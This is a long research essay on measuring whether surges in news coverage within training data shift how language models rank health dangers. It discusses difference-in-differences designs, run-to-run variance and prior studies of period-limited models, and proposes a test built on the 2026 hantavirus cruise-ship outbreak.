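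All these experiments covered the first few thousand steps of training, when OLMo 2 was improving fastest. A finished model would have trained on many more documents about the same subjects, so removing one batch might matter less. Repeating identical training produced slightly different results, which the researchers attribute to splitting the work across many processors. They ran each version three or five times to allow for this. Commercial developers rarely release models from repeated runs of the same training, so a small change in ranking between two of their models could be due to chance.

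Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, made their changes throughout a longer training run. They ran ten experiments at once on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion training tokens. They compared it with a model that had the same starting parameters and was trained on otherwise identical text in the same order. This isolates the effect of the changes much better than a comparison between two commercial models would.

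In one experiment, researchers took four texts about fictional but realistic subjects and had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. After every 1,000 training steps, a program checked how much the model being trained had learned and adjusted the number of paraphrases to add next. By the end, the added text totaled 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data, and the model correctly answered 25% of questions about the fictional subjects. A model trained without this text would be very unlikely to answer such specific questions correctly.

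Paraphrases are a reasonable stand-in for a news surge, since many outlets describe the same event in their own words. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that one text needs about 0.003% of the training data, which in their case was 6.5 million tokens, or about 6,500 articles of 1,000 tokens each. In a training set of five trillion tokens, the same share would be 150,000 articles. The 10,491 American newspaper articles that mentioned Zika in 2016 would be enough if the absolute amount matters, but far too few if the share matters. We can't determine from the experiment which matters, and larger models may need less repetition. Zika also wasn't a new subject in 2016, so a model would already have had some older text about it.

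Exact repetition had a smaller effect. When the researchers included test questions and their answers four times in the training data, accuracy on those questions rose by about one point. With 144 repetitions, it rose by 19 points. By the end of training, the model had lost much of what it gained from the repeated questions, so a few surviving copies of a news agency story would probably make little difference.

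These experiments show that more text about a subject helps a model learn facts about it. There is less evidence that more text changes a model's leanings, and none of the experiments asked models to rank dangers. If a model mainly learns facts from a surge in coverage, and the death toll is one of the most repeated facts, its death estimates should stay accurate or improve. If it then ranked the danger higher, the change would have to come from the associations in the coverage.

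### Rankings that match neither the text nor the world

*Cross-Care* ranked demographic groups within each disease to see, for example, whether a model links diabetes more strongly with Black or white Americans. Chen and colleagues used ten sentence templates, including one stating that patients with a disease "are usually" members of a certain group in America. The group that made the sentence most probable ranked first. The study did not directly test whether models rank diseases by how often their training text mentions them.

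They could then compare three rankings for each disease. One came from the model, one from the number of times that each group appeared near the disease in the Pile, and one from official American health statistics. They found usable statistics for only 15 of the 89 diseases. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Five groups form ten pairs, so if a model puts five pairs in the right order and five in the wrong order, τ is 0.

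For models trained only on the Pile, agreement with real prevalence was near zero at every size. Larger models with other training data did no better. Across all of these models, including post-trained versions, and across questions in four languages, the median agreement was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33.

The models' output also matched the training text less closely than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, differences in the training data "align with" the models' scores regardless of model size and design, but the results section describes the agreement on the top racial or ethnic group as "generally poor". For sex and gender, the models' rankings usually matched the text better than they matched real prevalence, but the match with the text weakened in larger models.

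In the Pile, Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost every disease. An order that hardly changes from one disease to another probably reflects how readily a model produces the words for each group, rather than anything it has learned about the diseases. This may explain why the text counts were such poor predictors. Similarly, "cancer" might rank high on a list of dangers simply because it is a common word, so a researcher would need to check how probable the word is in sentences unrelated to importance.

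*Cross-Care* therefore gives little evidence that a model's ranking simply follows the number of mentions. It doesn't rule out a salience effect, because the text that affects how a model ranks groups within a disease may differ from the text that affects how it ranks diseases by importance. The study also measured probabilities, whereas most chat users see only a model's written answers.

### Why fame and prevalence are hard to separate

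Common diseases usually get more text than rare ones, so a model that performs better on common diseases could be responding either to how common they are or to how much is written about them. A term's frequency in training text can differ widely from its frequency in medical practice. Jia and colleagues estimated that the abbreviation GBM, for the brain cancer glioblastoma, appeared with that meaning in about 204,000 documents in Dolma, an open training collection. It occurred only 1,824 times in a large set of hospital discharge notes. EOMI, which doctors write when a patient's eye movements are normal, appeared in an estimated 875 Dolma documents but 179,351 times in the notes.

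Models generally did better on abbreviations that appeared more often in their training text. But the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, correctly explained 96% of the 100 abbreviations, compared with 54% for a small model trained on Dolma. Capable models may therefore need few mentions to learn a fact. This is another reason to expect them to estimate deaths well for causes that kill steadily but get little news coverage.

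Jiang and colleagues tried to separate prevalence from fame in their study of rare diseases. Eight small open models put the correct diagnosis first for up to 41% of patients with the less rare diseases, but for no more than 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare ones. Much of this gap came from a few famous diseases. One of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases. When the researchers weighted diseases equally instead of patients, average accuracy on the less rare group fell to about 10%.

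They couldn't measure how often each disease appeared in the models' training data, so they used the number of patient records for the disease in their own collection, since better-known diseases tend to have more published cases. When they compared only diseases with similar numbers of records, 95% of the accuracy gap remained. They also paired less rare diseases with ultra-rare ones that had almost the same number of records, and the gap became slightly larger, but they found only 13 such pairs.

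At face value, this suggests that prevalence matters beyond fame. But the number of patient records is a crude measure of training text, and Jiang and colleagues say only that their checks limit how much exposure could explain. They also cite a competing analysis, Chen et al. (2026), which is separate from *Cross-Care*. It found that accuracy did not decline with rarity and attributed the differences between diseases to the number of mentions in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Its cases came from published reports, so even its rarest diseases had some medical literature. According to Jiang and colleagues, neither study isolates the effect of prevalence.

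A coverage surge avoids this problem because it can change a disease's fame while its prevalence stays the same. Studies that compare many diseases at one time cannot observe such a change, however carefully they match the diseases.

### Tests that change the prompt

Researchers often test language models for the availability heuristic by putting a recent or vivid example in the prompt. They might describe a plane crash and then ask how dangerous flying is. If the model rates flying as more dangerous than it does without the story, they conclude that the example biased the answer. This is a reasonable test of how prompts affect answers, but it doesn't measure the effect of training exposure.

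The bias tests by Malberg and colleagues illustrate the problem. To test for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, they describe a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to choose a budget. They ask the model what percentage to allocate, and in one of the two versions of the prompt they first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The same model answers both versions, so the training data is the same for both.

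The difference between the two approaches is easy to write down:

effect of the prompt = answer of model A to the vivid prompt − answer of model A to the plain prompt

effect of exposure = answer of model B to the plain prompt − answer of model A to the plain prompt

In the second line, model B's training text includes the surge and model A's does not, and the models are otherwise alike. Suppose model A estimates the risk at 20 out of 100 with the plain prompt and 30 with the vivid one, while model B estimates 35 and 45. The prompt test measures an effect of 10 points for both models. It does not measure the effect of the surge, which is the 15-point difference between their answers to the plain prompt.

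A model could also react strongly to a story in the prompt but show no effect from headlines in its training data, or the reverse. The model processes a story in the prompt while it answers, whereas a news article in the training data is one of billions of documents that each adjusted its parameters slightly. Prompt-based tests are more relevant to assistants that search the web, because search results put current headlines into the prompt. An assistant whose training data ends years before an outbreak could therefore still rank that outbreak too high.

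## How to compare models with different training cutoffs

The difference between an earlier model's answers and a later model's measures the effect of exposure only if the two models are otherwise alike, and commercial models never are. For example, the newer model may write longer lists, which would make it mention nearly every danger more often. Difference-in-differences removes such changes. Researchers measure how much the answers about hantavirus changed, then subtract the change in the answers about comparable diseases that stayed out of the news.

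### The design and its equation

The comparison needs treated issues, which had a surge in coverage between the earlier and later models' training cutoffs, and control issues, which had none. The controls should include both diseases that cause many deaths every year, such as malaria and heart disease, and rare dangers, such as tularaemia, a bacterial infection that people can catch from rabbits and ticks.

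Rare dangers such as tularaemia are a better guide than steady killers such as malaria to how often a model would have mentioned hantavirus without the surge. Malaria may already be on almost every list of serious health problems, so a model that writes longer lists can hardly mention it more often, though it might mention tularaemia twice as often. Steady killers are useful for judging how much a rise in hantavirus mentions matters. If hantavirus only overtakes tularaemia, little practical has changed, but a model that ranks it above malaria is giving bad advice about the world's priorities.

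The design fits in one equation:

y(i,m) = a(i) + b(m) + β·S(i,m) + error

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| y(i,m) | How highly model m ranks danger i | The share of the model's lists that include hantavirus |
| a(i) | Whatever is constant about the danger | Its usual burden, or how common its name is |
| b(m) | Whatever the model does to all dangers alike | Longer lists |
| S(i,m) | Exposure to a surge | 1 if danger i surged and model m trained on the coverage, otherwise 0 |
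| β | The average rise in y that the surge causes | The salience effect, if the burden stayed the same |
| error | Everything else | Chance differences between training runs |

With one treated danger, one control and two models, the estimate is a double subtraction:

β = (later − earlier, for hantavirus) − (later − earlier, for the control)

This works only if, without the surge, hantavirus would have changed by the same amount as the controls, an assumption called parallel trends. The change can be measured in percentage points or as a proportion, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the share of lists that include the controls rises from 20% to 30%, while the share that include hantavirus rises from 2% to 4%. Hantavirus rose by eight fewer points than the controls, but it doubled while they rose by half. Using controls that start near 2% avoids most of this problem, and researchers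 should choose the scale before they see any answers.

Researchers can check the assumption of similar trends on models whose training cutoffs all predate the surge. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) did a similar check for reactions to news posts and other posts. Before February 2021, when Facebook began changing its feed, a statistical test found no significant difference between the proportional changes in reactions to the two kinds of post (p = 0.42). In the later periods, they clearly diverged (p < 0.001). With only a few models, such a test could easily miss a real difference in trends, so passing it would be only mildly reassuring.

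Where the training data is public, S can be the logarithm of the number of mentions instead of just 0 or 1. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used this kind of measure on sentences from books. For each sentence, it took the difference in prediction error between an OLMo 2 model and a similar-sized model from Pythia, an older open family trained on the Pile. It then checked whether the error was lower for the family whose training data contained more copies of the sentence.

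Comparing the same sentence across models controls for how hard that sentence is to predict. But one model family may be better at predicting certain books, and those may be the books that appeared more often in its training data. The study therefore compared sentences only with others from the same book. Similarly, hantavirus should be compared with other infections rather than with plane crashes, because a newer model may have trained on more medical text of every kind.

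To test fading, β has to vary with time:

y(i,m) = a(i) + b(m) + β(k)·S(i,m) + error

Here k is the time between the surge and model m's cutoff. Researchers might estimate one β for cutoffs within six months of the surge, another for the following year and a third for anything later. Under the first hypothesis, the earliest β is above zero. Under the second, β then shrinks as k grows. Estimating several points on a curve creates more chances to mistake noise for a pattern. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) shows how to draw a margin of error around the whole curve at once, even when very few units received the treatment.

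### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers ask each of two models 200 times to list the world's most serious health problems. Hantavirus appears on 2% of the earlier model's lists and 9% of the later model's. The control diseases go from 2% to 3%.

estimate = (9 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 6 percentage points

A percentage p based on n lists has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. If we treat the controls as one disease and the four percentages as independent, the variances add up:

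sampling error = √[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 200] ≈ 0.027

The standard error is 2.7 points. The estimate is 2.2 times that, and its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 11.4 points, so many researchers would call the result significant. With 20,000 lists from each model and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 5.5–6.5 points.

That precision shows that these two models differ, but not that the surge made them differ. Only one training run included the surge, and another run on exactly the same text might have produced a model that put hantavirus on 4% of lists or on 13%. Asking the same two models for more lists doesn't measure this variation between runs.

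### Why more lists cannot replace more models

Models trained on identical text do give different answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the random starting values and the way the training text was shuffled into batches. Accuracy was mostly similar across runs of the same size, but the individual answers were not. To compare answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

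κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On two sets of science questions, κ between runs settled at about 0.5. If chance would produce 25% agreement, a κ of 0.5 means two runs gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. These models were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

Larger models may vary less between training runs, but results for rare disease names are still likely to be unstable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that separately trained models agree less reliably on infrequent tokens, and on content words such as "hantavirus", than on frequent tokens and function words like "the".

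*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a sense of scale. Its researchers repeated the same additional training with nothing changed but the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements. The results varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. If that ratio held in the invented example, the run error would be about 5.5 points. The two errors combine like this:

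total error = √[(run error² + sampling error²) / number of model pairs]

With one pair of models and 200 lists per model, the total error is 6.1 points, slightly more than the estimate. Increasing this to 20,000 lists per model reduces the error only to 5.5 points. With five independently trained pairs and 200 lists per model, the error is 2.7 points, so 2,000 lists from ten models give about half the error of 40,000 lists from two.

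Standard statistical software may not warn of these problems. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no real effect. The true variance was about 99 times what the usual formula estimated, on average. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%. The formula fails with one treated unit because the calculation fits that unit exactly, leaving nothing from which to estimate how much it varies by chance.

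A researcher who compares hantavirus with 100 other diseases has the same problem. Clustering the standard errors by disease allows for related answers about the same disease, but it does not help here. Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting such errors when only one cluster is treated. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) adds that very few controls are just as bad as very few treated units. A study therefore needs several models from before the surge and several from after it.

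Researchers can use diseases that had no surge in coverage to estimate how much salience changes between models by chance. Suppose they measure the change between two models for hantavirus and for 39 other rare infections. If the surge in hantavirus coverage had no effect, hantavirus would have a one in 40 chance of showing the largest increase. This assumes that the other infections vary about as much as hantavirus would have without its surge, so they should have similarly rare names.

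Another method allows for the small number of models directly. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes a correction by Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang that sets a stricter significance threshold when there are few clusters. The threshold comes from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus two. If each model is a cluster, an estimate from eight models has to be about 2.4 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 2, and an estimate from four models has to be 4.3 times. Two models leave zero degrees of freedom, so the test can't be done.

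*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) shows how fragile an estimate from a handful of models can be. It compared how four American and four Chinese models handled political requests, relative to other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference-in-differences was 18.4 percentage points, from 924 observations. The researchers then reassigned the American and Chinese labels among the eight models in all 70 possible ways, and about a quarter of the assignments gave a gap at least as large (p = 0.24). Without two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, the estimate fell to −0.9 points.

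### Earlier uses of the method

Researchers have already used difference-in-differences to measure how training on a text affects a model, in a setting much simpler than the news. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as the change in a model's ability to predict a text caused by training on that text. Measuring this change requires knowing how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it, which nobody can observe.

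They estimated this from held-out text that the model never trained on. Because developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, the researchers could measure how its predictions improved from one copy to the next:

memorisation = (improvement on the trained text) − (improvement on the held-out text)

The researchers measured improvement on both the training text and the held-out text from the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the former. Comparing the two kinds of text at a single checkpoint would be simpler, but the result would be misleading if the held-out text happened to be harder. Likewise, comparing hantavirus with tularaemia in a single model would confuse the effect of the news surge with how familiar each name already was.

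The method assumes parallel trends and no anticipation. Parallel trends means that the trained text would have become easier to predict at the same average rate as the held-out text if the model had not trained on it. No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are easy to accept here because the training data was in random order and the researchers knew when the model trained on each batch.

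They applied the method to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled about 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 from the held-out text, and measured each model's predictions at 96 points during its first pass through the data.

Every stretch of training text left a trace at first, but by the end of the pass many were no longer statistically detectable. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The immediate effect was stronger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate, which scales the adjustments each batch makes to the parameters. At the end of the pass, memorisation was strongest for the most recent text. Lesci and colleagues think this is because adjustments late in training are too small to overwrite much. They could also predict the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter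 model from much smaller models.

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the latest news does not necessarily come last in training. But some may add recent text in a late stage, as Pęzik and colleagues suspected of Claude Sonnet 4. A surge in coverage just before the cutoff could then affect the model unusually strongly.

These findings concern the prediction of particular passages, and a model could memorise an article about the Hondius without ranking hantavirus any higher. Also, unlike a comparison of commercial models, the study used saved copies from a single training run, so the size, mix of data and training method were the same throughout.

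*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) addressed the harder problem of comparing models from different developers. It used seven models to score 1,946 company earnings calls from 2024 on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk, then examined whether cutoffs explained the differences in scores. It notes that across developers, a cutoff is "almost perfectly collinear with the model itself". Each model has one cutoff, so researchers can't change the date while keeping the model the same.

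The paper compared calls instead of models. DeepSeek's cutoff was July 2024 and Qwen's was June 2024, so both could have been trained on news about the earlier calls but not the later ones. The other five models had cutoffs before or after the whole sample, so they served as a control for anything that changed in the calls during the year.

After its cutoff, DeepSeek's scores moved slightly further from the other models' average, by 0.020 compared with a typical distance of 0.46. Qwen's scores showed no reliable shift. DeepSeek's shift came mostly from subjective measures such as corporate culture, where knowledge of later events would help little, and sentiment showed no effect. This is only weak evidence against a salience effect, because the models were given the full text of each call and did not have to select the subjects themselves. The design is still useful for studying news surges.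 With enough surges on both sides of one model's cutoff, researchers could compare dangers within that model and use other models to remove general trends.

### Other explanations for a rise

The term b(m) only removes changes that affect all dangers equally. A new version might mention every rare infection more often because it trained on more medical papers, or its post-training might have encouraged warnings about pandemics. Either change would increase mentions of hantavirus even without a surge in news coverage. Placebo issues such as tularaemia and Q fever help detect these changes because they resemble hantavirus in everything but the coverage, so mentions of them would rise too.

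Testing models from several developers reduces the risk of mistaking a change one company made around the same time for an effect of news coverage. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, consistent differences between providers accounted for a third of the variation in scores. Averaging the seven models' scores ranked the calls fairly reliably on most measures, but the absolute scores were less reliable. The safest evidence is therefore a change between older and newer models from the same developer that recurs across developers. Comparing an old model from one company with a new one from another would mostly measure the difference between the companies.

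Comparing base models, which have had no post-training, removes one large source of such differences. Companies rarely offer base versions of their best systems, but developers of open models often do. When only post-trained models are available, randomness in post-training adds to the error. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instruction data with three random seeds each, and some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averages across the seeds correlated strongly with the original models' results, so averaging repeated runs can reveal a pattern that is not visible in a single run.

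The amount of noise varies too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) applied five post-training methods to three base models, again with three seeds each, and measured the models' agreement with Democratic positions. The typical variation between seeds was about six times as large for some combinations of model and method as for others, so researchers can't measure the run error on one model and assume it applies to the rest.

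Blurred cutoffs make the effect look smaller. If the earlier model has already trained on a quarter of the surge, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the comparison will measure only three quarters of it. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, but the comparison table in its *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at February 2025, five months earlier. The best check is to ask each model about the event with web search turned off. A model that can name the ship and the virus has trained on some of the coverage, whatever its stated cutoff.

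Coverage can also rise because a danger has become worse. Researchers could control for the burden known at each model's cutoff, but if coverage and burden always moved together, they couldn't separate the two effects. They would do better to choose surges in which the burden, including the harm experts expected at the time, hardly changed.

A surge may also affect the controls. An article about the Hondius might compare hantavirus with Lassa fever, which rodents also spread. If that moved Lassa fever up the lists, using it as a control would hide part of the salience effect. The opposite error can occur when a model always lists exactly ten dangers. Hantavirus can then enter the list only by replacing another danger, and if that danger is a control, the double subtraction counts the same change twice. Researchers can reduce both errors by leaving the length of the list open and avoiding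 controls that the coverage often mentions.

Picking surges after looking at the models' answers can also easily produce a false effect. If a researcher tests 20 dangers that had no salience effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A selection rule based only on news counts would prevent this. For example, the rule could include every danger whose weekly coverage rose to ten times its average for the previous year. Researchers should register the rule in advance, along with the models, controls, questions and main calculation.

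Registering a plan also makes later changes to it visible. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), a study of about 146,000 congressional press releases, had a registered plan to look for a change in em-dash use at November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. About 97% of the increase came in 2025. Without the plan, the researchers could easily have presented 2025 as the date they had expected. They ran one version of the planned analysis only after seeing the descriptive results, and they used a different unit from the one they had registered. They disclosed both departures, so readers can give that analysis less weight.

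Finally, two models can understand the same question differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, OpenAI's model gave one company's call a political risk score of 0.75 because the company had discussed import tariffs. Qwen's model mentioned the same discussion but scored the call zero. Similarly, one version of a model might take "most serious health problems" to mean the largest killers, while the next takes it to mean threats to watch. That change would raise hantavirus and every other outbreak disease. Testing all models on the same set of perhaps ten wordings would show whether a result depends on one phrase. Some of the wordings should state the criterion, such as deaths worldwide over the past ten years.

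### A test on the outbreaks of 2026

The Hondius outbreak suits this design because so few people died and the expected harm stayed low. It became public on 3 May, and ABC News' *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine* (2026) reports that there were no new cases after 25 May. A model with text up to June should therefore have trained on news from the whole active period. These pairs come closest to a fair comparison:

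| Earlier model | Stated cutoff | Later model | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | A later OpenAI model | After May 2026 |

The date for Sonnet 5 is its reliable knowledge cutoff. Its training data may run later, so researchers would need to check what it knows about the ship. The date for GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, is three days before the outbreak became public. A successor with a cutoff soon after May would leave little time for other events to affect the comparison.

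Four pairs are too few on their own. If rises and falls were equally likely, hantavirus would rise relative to its controls in all four pairs one time in 16, and in all five of five pairs one time in 32. The three Claude pairs also probably share much of their data and post-training, so they provide less evidence than three independent pairs would. At least two more developers should take part, preferably including one that publishes base models.

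Testing Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff in May 2026, could show whether the effect grows with exposure. If it trained on only part of the coverage, its result should fall between those of the January and June models. Comparing Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, with cutoffs in August 2025 and January 2026, provides a check for false alarms, because both cutoffs predate the ship and the salience of hantavirus should hardly differ between the two models. Older models are less suitable because hantavirus was also in the news in March 2025, after it killed Betsy Arakawa, the wife of the actor Gene Hackman.

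The main measure should be the share of open lists that include hantavirus. Estimates of yearly deaths should be a second measure, to show whether a rise in that share comes from a mistaken belief about the death toll. A larger rise for hantavirus than for almost all placebo infections, across models from several developers, would support the first hypothesis.

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be later models that answer factual questions about the Hondius correctly, and so did train on the coverage, but show no more change for hantavirus than for a typical placebo infection. The margin of error would also have to be small enough to rule out a rise of more than, say, two points. An estimate of zero with an interval from −8 to 8 would be inconclusive. A rise of the same size between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would also count against the hypothesis, because hantavirus would then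 be rising without a surge.

Hantavirus might also never appear on any model's list, whether the training cutoff falls before or after the surge. Reasoning might remove it every time, and Anthropic lists thinking as "always on" for Fable 5.1. To avoid getting zero mentions from every model, researchers could ask for 50 dangers instead of ten, or make the model choose between hantavirus and infections with similar tolls.

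Ebola is harder to interpret because deaths rose along with coverage. A model with a June cutoff should rank it higher than one with a January cutoff, whether the ranking follows deaths or headlines. A rise would therefore be weak evidence for the first hypothesis, but the absence of a rise would count against it.

Models with cutoffs in late 2026 could provide a better test, because WHO had counted more than 6,000 deaths by December. If news coverage shrank while deaths climbed, a ranking based on burden should put Ebola higher in those models than in the June ones, while a ranking based on recent attention should not. If coverage grew along with deaths, the comparison can't separate the effect of burden from that of attention, so researchers need to count the articles before querying the models.

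Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 in service only until 9 June 2027, so researchers who want answers from a model that predates the outbreak should collect and store them before then, even if the later models they need for comparison don't exist yet.

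## What models trained on limited periods have shown

No published study appears to have compared how models with cutoffs before, during and after a coverage surge rank a danger against causes of death that stay steady. The closest work on current chat models is *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), which found a correlation between media attention to countries and how two model families forecast armed conflict. The data run from 2020 to 2026, and both families' training cutoffs fall within those years, but the analysis does not compare results from before and after the cutoffs. The researchers interpret the correlation as an effect of exposure but acknowledge that they can't show this without access to the training data.

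Researchers who train models themselves know what text they added. Several have trained models on news from particular years or outlets, but none asked the models to rank dangers and then compared the rankings with the burden of each danger.

### Nine years of Indian newspapers

In *(Im)balance in the Representation of News?*, Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2021) used 3.86 million articles that the Times of India, The Hindu and India Today published between 2010 and 2018. They started from RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, and trained a separate copy on each newspaper's articles from each year, for a total of 27 models.

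They then looked at how the models completed the sentence "The main issue in India is ___". For each newspaper, they took the 50 most probable words from the 2010 model and from the 2018 model, and listed the words whose probability had changed most. The table shows some of them.

| Newspaper | More probable in 2018 | Less probable in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Times of India | unemployment, water, terrorism, jobs, GST | Kashmir, terror, security, Pakistan, inflation |
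| The Hindu | unemployment, corruption, water, jobs, GST | Kashmir, terrorism, terror, Pakistan, inflation |
| India Today | unemployment, corruption, poverty, water, GST | terrorism, Kashmir, terror, Pakistan, inflation |

GST, the goods and services tax that India introduced in 2017, rose in the models for all three newspapers, as did unemployment, while Kashmir fell in all three. The result for terrorism is less clear, because "terror" fell in all three but "terrorism" rose in the Times of India models. A test should therefore combine all the words for a danger, as with counts of mentions.

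These results show that a model's answer to an open question about priorities can change with the year of the news it trained on. They don't show a salience effect, because conditions in India changed too. Terrorists carried out a series of attacks on Mumbai between 2008 and 2010, and economic reforms dominated the later years. Chakraborty and colleagues showed the word lists to nine Indians who followed politics, and all nine attributed the changes to events. The study doesn't measure burden, such as deaths from terrorism or unemployment, so we can't tell whether the models' priorities moved more than conditions did.

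Completions of another sentence, "The economy of India is ___", come closer to separating the effect of coverage from that of real events. "Shrinking" became more probable in the models trained on The Hindu and India Today, while "growing" and "strong" became more probable in those trained on the Times of India. All three were covering the same economy, so the difference must come from their text or from chance in training. Chance is hard to rule out because there was only one model for each publication and year, and "slowing" and "weak" also became more probable in the Times of India models.

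The comparison of 2010 with 2018 also misses any surge in between. For example, a large anti-corruption movement spread across India in 2011, and the 27 models could show whether "corruption" peaked that year and then declined. Chakraborty and colleagues did plot every year for a sentence about which party people would vote for. In the models for all three newspapers, the balance shifted towards the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) around 2012 and 2013, before the party won the 2014 election. Yearly models can therefore pick up a change within a year or two.

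None of the 27 models is strictly period-limited. They all started from RoBERTa-base, which came out in 2019, so even the 2010 models had some knowledge of later years. For this reason, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on old Chinese texts, does not count a fine-tuned modern model as having a cutoff. The shared starting point can't explain the differences between the Indian models, but it may have made those differences smaller. India Today supplied about 27,000 political articles for 2011 and 197,000 for 2013, but every model trained for 20,000 steps, so some models went over their articles many more times than others.

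### News diets and an earlier training date

Comparing models trained on different coverage of the same week holds events constant. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) did this for the first months of Covid-19 in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*. They started with BERT, whose training data had no text about Covid, and trained each copy on a week of coronavirus stories from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio (NPR), with an average of 384 articles per copy.

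To measure what the news had changed, they divided the new probability of an answer by the old one:

score = P(word or its synonyms, after the news) / P(word, before the news)

If BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.2 and a copy trained on news gave "necessary" and its synonyms a combined 0.3, the score would be 1.5. Chu and colleagues compared these scores with American surveys from March to June 2020 that recorded people's main source of news. The scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of people who chose each answer, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. The scores' correlation fell to 0.19 without grouping synonyms.

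One survey question was whether the coronavirus was a major or a minor threat to the health of the US population. The Fox News model predicted a larger share of "minor" answers than the CNN model. Models trained on successive weeks of the New York Times predicted that the share of its readers answering "minor" would fall from about 45% in late January to about 25% over the next few months. The share in the surveys fell by a similar amount.

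Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure cause and effect. That caution applies to the survey respondents, who chose their own news, but not to the comparison between models. The Fox News and CNN models started from the same version of BERT, so the gap between them comes from the articles or from chance in training. The death toll that week was the same for both. This is the best evidence so far that coverage can change how serious a danger appears in a model's answers when the actual harm is the same.

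However, every article was about the coronavirus, whereas a surge in an ordinary training collection is mixed in with billions of other documents. The models were also tested on only one threat, and a model could rate the coronavirus a major threat while still ranking heart disease above it.

The method worked much less well for consumer confidence surveys, with an overall correlation of 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how the national economy had been doing, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. People know their own finances from experience, so models trained on news predict those answers poorly.

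Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, varied the training dates instead of the news source. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to predict whether the San Francisco Chronicle would cover a proposal before the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. They tested it on later proposals, then repeated the training with progressively older data. The F1 score in the table, out of 100, combines the share of predicted stories that the newspaper ran with the share of the newspaper's stories that the model predicted.

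| Training data up to the end of | Training examples | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,595 | 25.4 |
| 2019 | 1,289 | 18.9 |
| 2018 | 1,084 | 21.8 |
| 2017 | 867 | 19.5 |
| 2016 | 693 | 17.9 |

When Spangher and colleagues left 2020, the first year of the pandemic, out of the training data, the score fell by 6.5 points. Having fewer examples probably does not explain the drop, since the score rose again when they also left out 2019. The models were most likely to get Covid-19 proposals wrong, while their predictions about transport, firearms and the environment remained accurate. A much simpler model based on word counts showed the same pattern, so the drop did not depend on what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining.

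A model trained without examples from the surge underestimated how much attention the newspaper would give the subject. But predicting what an editor will print is a different task from judging how much harm something does. The pandemic also changed the actual burden of disease, not just the coverage.

### Yearly models that span Ebola and Zika

Models trained year by year have become common in finance, because a model trained on reports of a stock market crash can appear to predict the crash. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two series of these models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Each series has 26 models, one with a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT continues a text, as chat models do.

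The 1999 models trained repeatedly on 7 billion tokens of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. Each later model starts from the previous year's model, keeps its size and design, and trains on text from the new year. The 2013 and 2014 models are therefore more similar than any two commercial releases. However, a later model may lose older knowledge as training continues, which complicates any test of fading.

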